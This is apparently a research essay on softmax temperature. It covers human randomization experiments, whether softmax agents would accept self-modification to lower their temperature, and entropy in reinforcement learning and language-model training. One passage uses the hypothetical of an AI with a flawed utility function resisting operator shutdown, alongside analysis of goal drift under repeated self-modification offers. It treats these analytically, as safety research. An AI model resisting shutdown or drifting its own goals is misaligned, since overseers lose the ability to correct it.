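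Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. In three questions one lottery was at least as good in every respect, in three more one was clearly better, and in the other four neither was clearly better. Each question first appeared three times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Later the experimenters told the students that seven of the questions would be repeated, then asked each of them three times in a row. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so a student couldn't gain by collecting a varied set of lotteries.

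When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on the four hard questions. In a final questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched when the repeats came in a row said they had done so deliberately, most often to hedge or diversify. None of them called it a mistake, though 12% said they had changed their minds.

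Switching alone would be weak evidence, because any agent that independently takes the better option 73.1% of the time will give mixed answers in 59% of sets of three. The repeats in a row are more informative because tastes have little time to change and there is nothing new to learn. The students typically took 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and about 2 seconds for each repeat, barely long enough to move the mouse. Still, Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out random changes in taste between questions. A diner whose appetite could change within two seconds would look just like one who wanted variety.

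In the same experiment, 29% of subjects paid at least once to let a simulated coin flip choose between the lotteries. They could do this once per question, for one token worth five cents, and did so mostly on hard questions. This is harder to attribute to taste shocks, because a student who knew which lottery they preferred would have had no reason to buy the flip. Some may have bought it to avoid responsibility for the decision, a motive that about a tenth of the deliberate switchers mentioned. The other 71% may have had no wish to randomize, or may have realized they could vary their own answers without paying.

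The students' behaviour doesn't fit a softmax agent that cares only about average winnings. In one easy comparison, the average payouts differed by half a token, and at most 6% of the students switched. In one hard comparison, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, and at least 39% switched when the repeats were far apart. Such an agent would have switched more often when the difference was smaller, whatever its temperature.

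Higher stakes made no clear difference either. Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 students at another university one of the hard questions, with prizes ten times as large, and 50% of them switched, compared with 45% in the main experiment. A fixed temperature predicts much less switching when the prizes grow, whether T reflects how hard it is to choose precisely or how much the agent values spreading its choices. The result fits a motive that grows with the prizes, such as hedging between a safer lottery and a riskier one. But the sample was small, and the students came from a university known for mathematics.

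Switching in a row also had a weak positive correlation (0.22) with Allais-type choices, which violate the independence axiom. An agent that values entropy violates this axiom too.

*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome, using new lotteries and no paid coin. When the repeats were far apart, 38% of decisions on hard questions and 34% on easy ones differed from the student's first answer. When the repeats came in a row, the figures were 27% and 20%. So at least some of the switching seems to come from forgetting or inattention, but more than half of it remained when the students knew they were answering the same question.

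Students in this study switched most when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize was worse in some other way. Manghi and colleagues conclude that people strategically try the high-stakes lottery now and then. I think the pattern also fits a less deliberate process, in which attention drifts between the top prize and the risk of getting nothing. Such an agent might want steadier attention.

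Statistical comparisons also support deliberate randomization. Dong and Liu (2019), in *Stochastic Choice*, fitted a model in which people choose their own probabilities and compared it with several models of random error or random preference. Their model fitted better for 30% to 89% of subjects, depending on the alternative, and worse for at most 2%. These results don't show whether people would defend their randomness if someone pointed it out.

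### Letting people correct themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied whether people stand by choices that break rules they accept. They first asked 110 subjects which of several rules they would accept for choosing lotteries on their behalf. The subjects then made 33 choices of their own. Finally, the experimenters showed each subject every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone, and any of these decisions might determine their pay.

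About 85% of the subjects accepted each sensible rule, while about 10% accepted the opposite rules. In 468 conflicts between their choices and sensible rules, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time.

One of the rules, "consistency", excludes random choice by requiring someone who chooses one lottery over another to always do so. Of the subjects who accepted it, 46% later broke it. When they saw the resulting 52 conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to comply in 79% of cases, and they never kept their choices and dropped the rule. This is what we would expect if the variation was a mistake, because a person who wanted to vary their choices and understood the rule would have rejected it.

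The result seems to conflict with the deliberate switching that Agranov and Ortoleva found. The experiments may have prompted different thoughts. People who are asked the same question three times in a row may see a chance to diversify, while people who are shown two contradictory answers beside a rule may think they made an error. People may also accept a rule in the abstract without noticing that it forbids hedging. Nielsen and Rehbeck say that their experiment can't identify a preference for randomization.

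Subjects were less willing to change their lottery choices when those choices conflicted with the independence axiom. They changed them in 34% of those conflicts and left 47% unresolved. Some may have wanted to violate the axiom, but rules about mixtures of lotteries are hard to follow, so some subjects may not have understood the conflict.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one rule at a time to test whether people revise their choices to fit a sensible rule more readily than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that someone who chooses a lottery from three should still choose it when one of the others is removed. They found none for consistency, but that comparison has very little power because there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of the consistency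 rule. It therefore hardly weakens the finding that people corrected most of their inconsistent choices. The paper also reports a new experiment with 451 people online, which confirmed the original results with smaller effects but tested only the rule about removing a lottery.

According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to determine whether people violate axioms such as independence by mistake or on purpose. Both main methods involve some instruction or persuasion, so the answer may depend on what participants are told. In work by Humphrey and Kruse that Bayle and colleagues discuss, people kept violating independence even after reading arguments for it.

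### From people to artificial agents

I think people's choices vary partly because of errors that they will correct and partly because of hedging, which a minority will even pay for. In Agranov and Ortoleva's main experiment, 23% of the students switched only when the repeats of a question were far apart, as we would expect from mistakes or changing tastes, while 61% switched both then and when the repeats came in a row. An average over these students wouldn't give us any particular person's κ.

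These experiments also didn't offer people a lower temperature. A student who buys one coin flip has shown that they like randomness in that choice, but not that they want to stay equally random in every later choice. A student who corrects two contradictory answers might still refuse an hour of training that would prevent similar errors.

An artificial agent needn't share the motives behind the human results either. People may randomize because they fear regret or would rather not be responsible for a decision. The noise interpretation fits a program that scores its options by utility alone and then picks among them with a random number generator, but a program whose objective includes an entropy bonus may prefer its choices to be random. Both points hold whether the students in these experiments liked to diversify or were simply confused.

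Some tests are easier to run on a program. A tester can restore it to the same saved state before each offer, so that neither memory nor fatigue affects the answer, and can repeat the offer thousands of times. If the tester can read the program's objective, they can also check whether it includes the term κT log n. When the program always has the same number of options, this term doesn't affect which choices are best, so the designer would have had no reason to think about it. The term would start to matter if the program could choose its own sets of options or change how heavily its objective penalizes precision.

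## Whether the decision to self-modify is itself random

The analysis so far assumes that the agent responds to the offer without error. But if softmax governs all of the agent's choices, it also governs its choice of whether to modify itself. The agent may then turn down a lower temperature that would improve its results, or accept one that would worsen them.

### A single offer

Suppose an agent at T = 1 can accept or decline a permanent switch to always taking the better option. It will then face N choices, each between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. To decide, the agent adds up what those choices would be worth to it with and without the switch, and applies the softmax rule to the two totals.

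If the agent's randomness is error, the switch adds 0.269 to the value of each later choice, so the agent accepts with probability 1/[1 + exp(−0.269N)], where N is the number of later choices. If the agent's objective rewards spread, the switch subtracts 0.313 per choice, and the probability of accepting is 1/[1 + exp(0.313N)]. If the objective penalizes precision and the switch removes that penalty, the agent gains 0.380 per choice.

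| Later choices that depend on the switch | Makes mistakes | Wants spread | Pays for precision, which becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% | 59% |
| 10 | 94% | 4.2% | 98% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 1 in 40 trillion | almost 100% |

When only one later choice depends on the switch, all three agents are about equally likely to accept or decline it. When a hundred later choices depend on it, each agent almost always picks the option it prefers, although its temperature is still 1. If precision took as much effort as before and the switch only made the third agent exert more, that agent would lose 0.313 per choice and accept the switch as rarely as the agent that wants spread.

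A softmax agent therefore acts much like a maximizer when the gap in utility is many times its temperature. This limits how much softmax can improve safety. Suppose an AI with a flawed utility function expects more utility from staying switched on than from letting its operators shut it down, and the gap is 20 times its temperature. It accepts the shutdown about once in 500 million cases, so replacing argmax with softmax hardly changes its behaviour. Uncertainty about the distant future helps only if it makes the two expected utilities nearly equal. An agent can be very unsure how much it would achieve by staying on and still be quite sure that it would achieve more than by shutting down.

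The table also assumes that the noise stays the same size as the stakes grow. If the error-prone agent instead misjudges the gain per choice and multiplies its estimate by N, the noise grows along with the gain, and the agent accepts 57% of the time however many choices the switch affects. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment switched answers about as often when the prizes were ten times as large, so I wouldn't rely on high stakes to make every noisy agent decisive.

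### Repeated offers

An agent that can rewrite itself will probably have more than one chance to do so. Suppose it gets an offer before every choice, and each choice counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At any offer, all its choices from then on count as much as ten present choices, so the row for N = 10 applies to every offer, provided the agent treats each one as its last.

If each offer lets the error-prone agent choose a temperature of 0, 1 or 2, an agent at T = 1 picks zero 91.7% of the time, stays where it is 6.2% of the time and doubles its temperature by mistake 2.1% of the time. At T = 2 it makes more mistakes, but still picks zero 70.8% of the time. Once it reaches zero, it makes no more mistakes and stays there, because zero is its best setting. Softmax always gives the best of three options at least a one-third chance, so the probability that the agent is still above zero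 after ten offers is at most (2/3)^10, or 1.7%.

This happens only if the agent is offered a temperature of exactly zero. If it can only halve or double its temperature, it halves it 93% of the time at T = 1, but only 51.3% of the time at T = 1/16 and almost exactly half the time at T = 1/32. By then its mistakes are so rare that it has almost nothing to gain from cooling further, and this gain shrinks faster than the temperature does. The agent keeps moving among very low temperatures without settling on one. It behaves like a maximizer when choosing between options worth 1 and 0, but it can still raise its temperature.

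The agent that wants spread accepts each offer to switch permanently to argmax with a probability of only 4.2%. After 50 offers, the probability that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.958^50, or about 88%. Repeated offers can thus turn an agent into a maximizer even if it strictly prefers its present temperature.

Patience slows the drift considerably. If the agent's future weighs as much as ten present choices, the agent has an even chance of having switched after about 16 offers. This rises to about 365 offers if its future weighs as much as 20 choices, and about 8,400 if it weighs as much as 30.

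The drift lasts only if the switch also removes the entropy term from the agent's objective. Without that term, the agent values its future at 10 as a maximizer and 7.31 as a softmax agent, so it stays a maximizer. If the switch changes only the choice rule, the agent always picks the highest-scoring option but still scores its policies by expected utility plus entropy. At the next offer, it compares 10 for remaining a maximizer with 13.13 for returning to softmax, and it returns with certainty, whereas as a softmax agent it could refuse the original switch only with some probability. A softmax agent that foresees this return has less to lose from switching, because the switch affects only one choice, and it may accept as often as 42% of the time.

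*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) describes one way to stop goals from drifting. Its system acts at random in a random environment and may rewrite its own goals, but it also pursues a "meta-goal" of making each change of goals smaller than the last by a fixed factor, at least on average. If each change is half the size of the one before, the changes add up to at most twice the first. The softmax agent's drift has no such limit, because the fiftieth offer would change it as much as the first. But in the simplest version of the proposal, the system can't modify the meta-goal. A softmax agent that could modify it would face the same 4.2% chance on that choice, if as much were at stake.

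### Whether the agent would stop the offers

An agent that foresees the drift might give something up to stop the offers. Whether it would do so depends on whether it also wants its choices about itself to vary.

If the agent values entropy, it values an offer to switch because the offer adds an option to its menu. A single offer with ten later choices at stake is worth 0.043 to it, even though the new option is bad. If it expects an offer before every choice, it accepts each with a probability of 3.2%, a little less than before, because switching would also end the later offers. It has an 80% chance of having switched after 50 offers, but this drift isn't a malfunction by its own objective, since it would give up as much as 0.32 to keep the offers coming.

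An agent might instead want variety in its ordinary choices but regard randomness in choices about its own code as error. It then loses 0.131 on average from a single offer, which is a 4.2% chance of losing 3.13. A stream of offers does far more damage. Let g be the advantage of declining the present offer, and p the chance of accepting any offer. By declining, the agent secures 0.313 now, and it keeps its advantage at the next offer only if it declines again, so

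g = 0.313 + 0.9(1 − p)g, where p = 1/[1 + exp(g)]

The solution is g = 0.847 and p = 30%. Because the agent expects to slip later, it has less to gain by holding out now, so it is more likely to slip now. It accepts seven times as often as an agent that treats each offer as its last, and it would give up to 2.54 to stop the offers for good.

The other agents have simpler preferences. The error-prone agent gains 2.52 on average from a single offer to become a maximizer, so it welcomes that offer. If the only offer were to double its temperature, it would accept by mistake 25% of the time and lose 0.274 on average, so it would prefer not to receive the offer. An agent that must make an effort to be precise, and accepts half of all offers when it makes none, would give up 0.650 to avoid considering a switch that only made it work harder. About four fifths of that amount is due to the effort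 of declining, and the rest to the risk of accepting anyway.

### Small errors that compound

All these figures depend on one offer or one stream of offers. In a more general case, the agent can rewrite its whole policy at every step. Everitt and colleagues proved that this ability is harmless for a perfect maximizer that judges the future by its current utility function. Tětek and colleagues studied what happens when the maximizer is slightly imperfect.

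They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the action it takes, given everything that has happened so far, has an expected value within ε of the best available. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a number below 1. The most an agent can lose from any step onward is therefore 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start. By step t, its rewritten policy may do worse than its original policy would have done from that point on, and the expected loss can be as large as

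min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ from step t onward is discounted to γ^(t−1)δ at the start. To be an ε-optimizer at the start, the agent only needs to keep this discounted loss at or below ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.026 at the tenth and 1.75 at the fiftieth. From step 67 on it is 10, the most the agent can lose. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this bound. The agent can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0, and at every step it replaces its policy with the next one in a list. The first 66 policies take the good action, and all later ones take the bad action. Discounted to the first step, the loss from adopting the list is less than 0.01, because the bad actions come so late.

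How much this matters depends on why the designers made the agent discount. If they really care so little about step 67, they have lost almost nothing. But if they added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the agent satisfies its specification without doing what they want.

Errors from imperfect knowledge don't compound in this way. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by as much as ε at each step, it may lose as much as 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step, which is 0.2 in the example. The imperfect optimizer's possible loss starts smaller but overtakes this at step 30. The misinformed agent never adopts a policy that its utility function rates lower, and that function stays fixed and nearly right, so each policy it adopts is as good a guess as the first. An imperfect optimizer's losses can compound because its next policy may be slightly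 worse even by the utility function it is using. Tětek and colleagues prove limits similar to the misinformed agent's for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor.

Setting ε to zero gives the result of Everitt and colleagues, with a small correction. The agent's later policies are as good as its first with probability one, but not in every conceivable case, because even a perfect maximizer loses nothing by ignoring an event with probability zero.

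These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every ε-optimizer will deteriorate, and their model leaves out any humans who might notice and repair the damage. They also leave some questions unexamined, including how the analysis would change for agents whose random errors vary in size. They name one model of interest for that question, the information-theoretic bounded rationality of Ortega and colleagues, which treats softmax as a trade-off between utility and information.

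Another question is whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. In the stream of offers above, foreseeing its errors made the agent less reluctant, raising its chance of accepting from 4.2% to 30%. The result would differ if the agent could act on that foresight without error by stopping the offers. Tětek and colleagues doubt that self-knowledge would necessarily help in their model, because any deliberation about the agent's errors is subject to the same errors. An information-theoretic agent may be unable to deliberate about its errors at all, because, according to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), it can't reason about the cost of its own resources.

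### A bound on the average

We can say something about how far a softmax agent falls short of the best. It chooses the probabilities that maximize expected utility minus T times relative entropy from an even split. A policy that always takes the best option, worth u*, scores u* − T log n on that objective. Softmax scores at least as much, and because the penalty is never negative, its expected utility is at least its score. Therefore

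E[u] ≥ u* − T log n

In the example at T = 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.693, while the actual shortfall is 0.269. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the same argument for an agent that makes a long series of choices and takes the penalty into account when planning. The shortfall per step, averaged with the agent's discounting, is again at most T log n. They prove that it is usually much smaller at low temperatures, because it falls exponentially as 1/T rises, at a rate that depends on the problem. The same is true of a single choice between 1 and 0, where at T = 0.1 the bound is 0.069 but the agent loses only 0.000045 on average.

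The theorem on self-modification doesn't apply with ε set to this average, because the action an ε-optimizer actually takes must be within ε of the best, and a softmax agent can draw any action, however bad. With options worth 1 and −4 at T = 1, for example, the agent loses nothing in 99.3% of cases and 5 in the rest, for an average loss of only 0.033. Over many ordinary choices, the good draws make up for the bad ones, but a permanent modification is drawn only once, so later draws can't offset a bad one.

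I think the discounting argument carries over to averages, since it only compares expected losses at different times, but the resulting guarantee is weak. At T = 1, with two options and γ = 0.9, an average shortfall of 0.693 per step adds up to 6.93 out of a possible 10, even before counting modifications among the options. Dividing by γ^(t−1) pushes this bound above 10 by the fifth step, where it no longer guarantees anything.

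### Not knowing one's own temperature

The agents so far know their own temperature, but an agent can also be wrong about it. Suppose an agent learned the value of each situation while choosing at T = 1, and someone then runs it at T = 2. It expects an average of 0.731 from a choice between options worth 1 and 0, but gets 0.622. Expected utility on a fixed menu falls as temperature rises, or stays the same if the options are equally good. An agent that values only utility and runs hotter than it assumes will therefore overrate every fixed menu whose options differ in value.

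The error grows when a plan needs many good choices in a row. An agent that believes its temperature is 0.25 expects to get ten such choices right 83% of the time. If its temperature is really 0.5, it succeeds 28% of the time. It would therefore choose long plans over safe alternatives that are worth much more.

Underestimating its own temperature also makes an error-prone agent less likely to lower it. An agent that runs at T = 2 but believes it runs at T = 1 expects to gain 2.69 from becoming a maximizer for ten choices, but would actually gain 3.78. It accepts the offer 79% of the time, and would accept 87% of the time if it knew its true temperature.

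An agent with a record of its choices could discover that its temperature is higher than it assumes. At T = 2 it takes the worse option 38% of the time, but it expects to do so only 27% of the time. After about 107 choices, on average, the record favours the true temperature over the assumed one by 20 to 1. If a designer ran an agent hotter than it was trained to keep it from planning well, the designer would have to expect the agent to notice, unless it had no memory of its past choices.

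A system may have little information about its own temperature. A language model's operator sets its sampling temperature from outside, and Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that the model has no direct access to the setting. It can only infer the temperature from the text it has already written. When they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they told it that it did, it correctly guessed "relatively low" in a run at 0.5 but gave no accurate answer in a run at 1.5. They count a correct inference of this kind as a minimal form of introspection.

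Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model isn't introspecting when it infers its temperature from its own text, since anyone else could make the same inference from that text. They asked four models available in June 2025 to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. In a second study, which used only temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, the models did no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. Song and colleagues say that larger models might do better, and mention earlier work that found some privileged self-knowledge in models trained for it. A language model's temperature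 applies to each word rather than each decision, so a model could vary its wording a lot and still choose the same plan every time.

This ignorance would hamper some agents more than others. If the randomness is error, the agent would choose a temperature of zero without needing to know its current one, because zero is best from any starting point. An agent whose objective rewards spread in its choices needs to know whether its running temperature matches the one in that objective. If the objective has T = 1 and the operator runs the agent at T = 2, the agent scores 1.285 when it could score 1.313, and it would lower its temperature, but only to 1.

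## What happens when a trained system's temperature is learned

Some training methods adjust an agent's temperature automatically. An algorithm changes the agent's parameters to raise a score, but the agent doesn't compare its present self with a modified one, as it does in the offer discussed so far, and it may not represent the score at all. The same question matters in both cases: whether a lower temperature does better by a given objective. We would expect training to remove randomness if the objective is reward alone, but to leave some if the objective includes a fixed bonus for entropy. A trained agent that came to share the objective would have the same reason to accept or refuse a lower temperature, but nothing guarantees that it would share it.

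### A floor under the entropy

Soft actor-critic is an algorithm that trains real and simulated robots by trial and error. In its original version, the agent maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. This is the perturbed-utility objective with α in place of T, and the best policy under it is random. An engineer has to choose α, and a value that works for one task can fail on another because the effect of α depends on its size relative to the rewards.

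*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) removed that choice. Its agent maximizes reward alone, but its average entropy must stay above a floor. The algorithm raises α when the entropy is below the floor and lowers α when it is above.

The entropy floor is mathematically a fixed information budget, though it looks like a taste for variety, and the learned temperature is the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. An agent with such a budget should use all of it. Haarnoja and colleagues expect their agent's entropy to usually sit at the floor, because the policy with the highest return is deterministic when the agent can observe everything relevant.

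Engineers lower the entropy floor for the agent, which can't lower it itself. When Haarnoja and colleagues tested their trained agents, they removed the noise and used the average action. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that in most environments the usual target is higher than the entropy of any good policy, and gradually lowers the target during training. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a falling target.

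Engineers want the entropy floor because of what the agent learns while acting randomly. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in about two hours. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. They attribute this robustness to the entropy term. On this view, randomness is a means of learning, so an agent that cared only about reward would give it up once it had learned enough.

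### Tuning the entropy weight

Two methods adjust the entropy weight to improve a score. Both use a "metagradient". The algorithm updates the policy, works out how a slightly different weight would have changed the updated policy's score, and moves the weight in the direction that improves it.

*Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) scores the temperature by the estimated value of the updated policy's average action at the start of a task, which is close to scoring it by reward alone. The average action contains no noise, so the score doesn't penalize noise directly, and the temperature can affect the score only by changing which action the policy settles on. Late in training, the learned temperature "almost converges to zero", as the noise interpretation predicts for an agent that values only reward.

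However, starting with a low temperature would have been a mistake. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, Wang and Ni also ran ordinary soft actor-critic at fixed temperatures from about 0.05 down to 0.001, and the lower temperatures gave worse final results. Their own method, which started at a high temperature and then cooled, reached a final return about 10% higher than those of the other algorithms. Noise helped the short-sighted diner in the restaurant example for the same reason.

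The score in Wang and Ni's method measures reward, but its estimate of value also counts the entropy of later actions. When they removed that entropy, performance fell clearly on two of the four tasks. They suspect that the stricter score discouraged exploration. An objective that counts only reward can therefore lead an agent to lower its temperature so early that it earns less reward, if the calculation looks only one update ahead.

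In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) tuned the entropy weight along with several other settings but kept a fixed entropy bonus in the outer score. That makes the outer score a perturbed-utility objective, so we expect the tuned weight to stay positive. It starts at 99% of the fixed weight and can't exceed it. With extra auxiliary tasks, the method raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 243% of human level to 364%. This is weak evidence either way about entropy, because the gain came from tuning many settings together. The tuned settings rose and fell during training in ways the researchers say no one could have designed by hand, though they add that this doesn't prove the changes helped.

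### Why language models lose entropy in training

Developers train language models to reason by giving them mathematics or programming problems and rewarding the answers that a checking program accepts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the objective as the expected reward from the checker, with no term for entropy. Training can make such a model less random even if the sampling temperature stays fixed. It can increase the differences between the scores the model gives to tokens (words or pieces of words), which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

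Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average entropy of the models' choices of the next token. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. Entropy then kept falling to nearly zero while performance levelled off. They fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H with the curve

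R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy runs out, accuracy reaches b − a, which the curve treats as a ceiling. For one family of models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

The fitted curve suggests that training also changes which answers the model favours, rather than only lowering its temperature. An agent with fixed utilities that lowers its temperature *T* gains *T* units of expected utility for each nat of entropy it gives up, and *T* approaches zero as the entropy does. On the fitted curve, the gain per nat falls only to *a*.

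Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Let A be an answer's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's average answer. For one idealized training rule, called natural policy gradient, a small step of size η changes entropy by about

−η Cov(log p, A)

The covariance is positive when the model's more likely answers tend to be better. If a model gives a right answer, worth 1, with probability 73.1% and a wrong one, worth 0, otherwise, the covariance is 0.197, so entropy falls. If it gives the right answer only 26.9% of the time, the covariance is −0.197, so entropy rises until the two answers are equally likely and then falls. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, changes in entropy closely followed the covariance for a similar rule. That covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems.

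This agrees with what the noise interpretation predicts when reward is the only objective. But cooling doesn't necessarily improve a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated. Cooling makes a model give its preferred answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong.

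### Adding something to the reward

Cui and colleagues also tried objectives that match the other two interpretations. Adding an entropy bonus gives the perturbed-utility objective. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept the entropy stable, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.01 can have a large effect because it is multiplied by the entropy, which would be 11.9 nats at every token for a model that chose evenly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The stable setting preserved randomness, as the perturbed-utility interpretation predicts, but gave no better accuracy than the other baselines.

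Penalizing relative entropy from a reference version of the model gives the costly-precision objective, with that version as the default. Entropy again stayed stable, as we would expect when the objective penalizes each further departure from the default, but accuracy got worse. Both added terms therefore affected randomness as the theory predicts, but neither helped with accuracy, which was the developers' goal.

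The paper's two remedies for lost entropy change little of the training rule. At the first step of one run, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens, so a few tokens accounted for much of the lost entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of each update, while KL-Cov penalizes large changes on the tokens with the highest covariance. With KL-Cov, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. The larger model's greater gain fits the paper's explanation that a more capable model has more good answers to find if it keeps exploring.

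Cui and colleagues tested these models with the sampling temperature lowered to 0.6 on some tests, and always took the most likely token on the rest. They had protected randomness during training and then removed much of it for testing, as engineers also do with soft actor-critic.

Later work casts doubt on treating entropy as a single quantity that a model trades for accuracy. Cui and colleagues had already said that their curve isn't universal, since other researchers saw different patterns. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that entropy gave no stable ranking of accuracy. Token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, with a clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model's output may be random because it can produce several good solutions or because it can't produce any, and an average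 over tokens mixes the two cases. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the updates that expand entropy from those that contract it, and controls entropy by reweighting the two kinds.

Raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse, according to *STARE* (2026). The scaling property of softmax suggests why. If developers raise the temperature from 1 to 2, training can restore the old probabilities by doubling the differences between the model's scores. Even at a fixed temperature, training can still change how random the model's choices are by changing those scores.

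### Models that set their own temperature

A language model can also produce the temperature as part of its output. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) added small networks to existing models. These networks use the model's internal state to set a temperature for each token, along with a cutoff, called top-p, that excludes unlikely tokens. The researchers trained only the added networks, for 400 steps.

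The training objective doesn't match any of the three interpretations. It raises the probability of the next token in a set of worked solutions, so it favours temperatures at which the model's probabilities match how often each token is correct. Under this objective, a model should be random only where it is unsure. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0. The best temperature is 1 if the higher-scoring token is correct 73.1% of the time, 0.5 if it is correct 88.1% of the time, and zero if it is always correct.

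The networks' learned temperature averaged 0.72 when the prompt contained no instructions about randomness. This figure partly reflects the designers' choices. The model's top prediction was already correct on many tokens, which pushed the temperature toward zero, so the designers randomly ignored a large share of those tokens (60%, for example) in training. They also gave less weight to tokens with very low predicted probability, which would otherwise have pushed the temperature up.

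The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model and test | Always the likeliest token | Temperature 1 | Self-set temperature and cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B, AIME | 51.7 | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 56.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
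| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 59.6 | 65.7 | 66.5 |

Wang and colleagues also used the correct answers to find the best single temperature for each test. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, it was 0.3 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.8 on another mathematics competition. The temperatures the networks set for themselves came within a point of the accuracy achieved with these best settings. The researchers report that the networks chose lower temperatures where taking the most likely token worked well.

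GPT-OSS-20B lost about 13 points on AIME when it always took the likeliest token. AIME has only 60 problems here, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a loss of this kind would be impossible for the error-prone agent. That agent's scores are its utilities. A language model's scores measure how likely each token is to come next, and the likeliest token may not lead to the best answer. If option i has score z_i and reward r_i, a small rise in the inverse temperature β changes expected reward at the rate

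Cov(z, r)

The covariance between scores and rewards can have either sign. When scores and rewards are equal, it is the variance of utility, which is never negative. At T = 1, this covariance also determines how fast entropy falls under natural policy gradient, so training removes entropy fastest where lowering the temperature would help most.

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose a temperature between 0.6 and 1.5 for each token, using the same reward for correct answers that trained its text. The temperature rose early in training, fell, and rose again near the end, whereas under the noise interpretation it should have fallen to 0.6 and stayed there. The trained model chose higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations and final answers. Cui and colleagues measured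 smaller covariances on hard problems, which suggests that likely tokens are a poorer guide to success there. If so, the model has less to gain from lowering its temperature on those problems.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the late rise in temperature as a way of preserving diverse solutions. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because each answer earns its reward separately and the objective has no term for diversity. Late in training, the differences between the model's scores may have grown so large that a temperature of 1.2 adds little randomness and has little effect on reward. With the learned temperature, average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 30.5% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 40.9% for one with 4 billion, compared with 29.4% and 39.6% for the best fixed temperature.

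Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) learned a temperature for use only during training in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*. They prove that, apart from extreme cases, any given answer is most likely at one particular temperature. For example, suppose an answer consists of ten choices, each between a token with a score of 1 and a token with a score of 0, and it takes the higher-scoring token nine times. That answer is most likely at T = 0.46, where the higher-scoring token has a 90% chance of being chosen each time. Their method favours temperatures that make good answers likely and avoids those that make bad answers likely.

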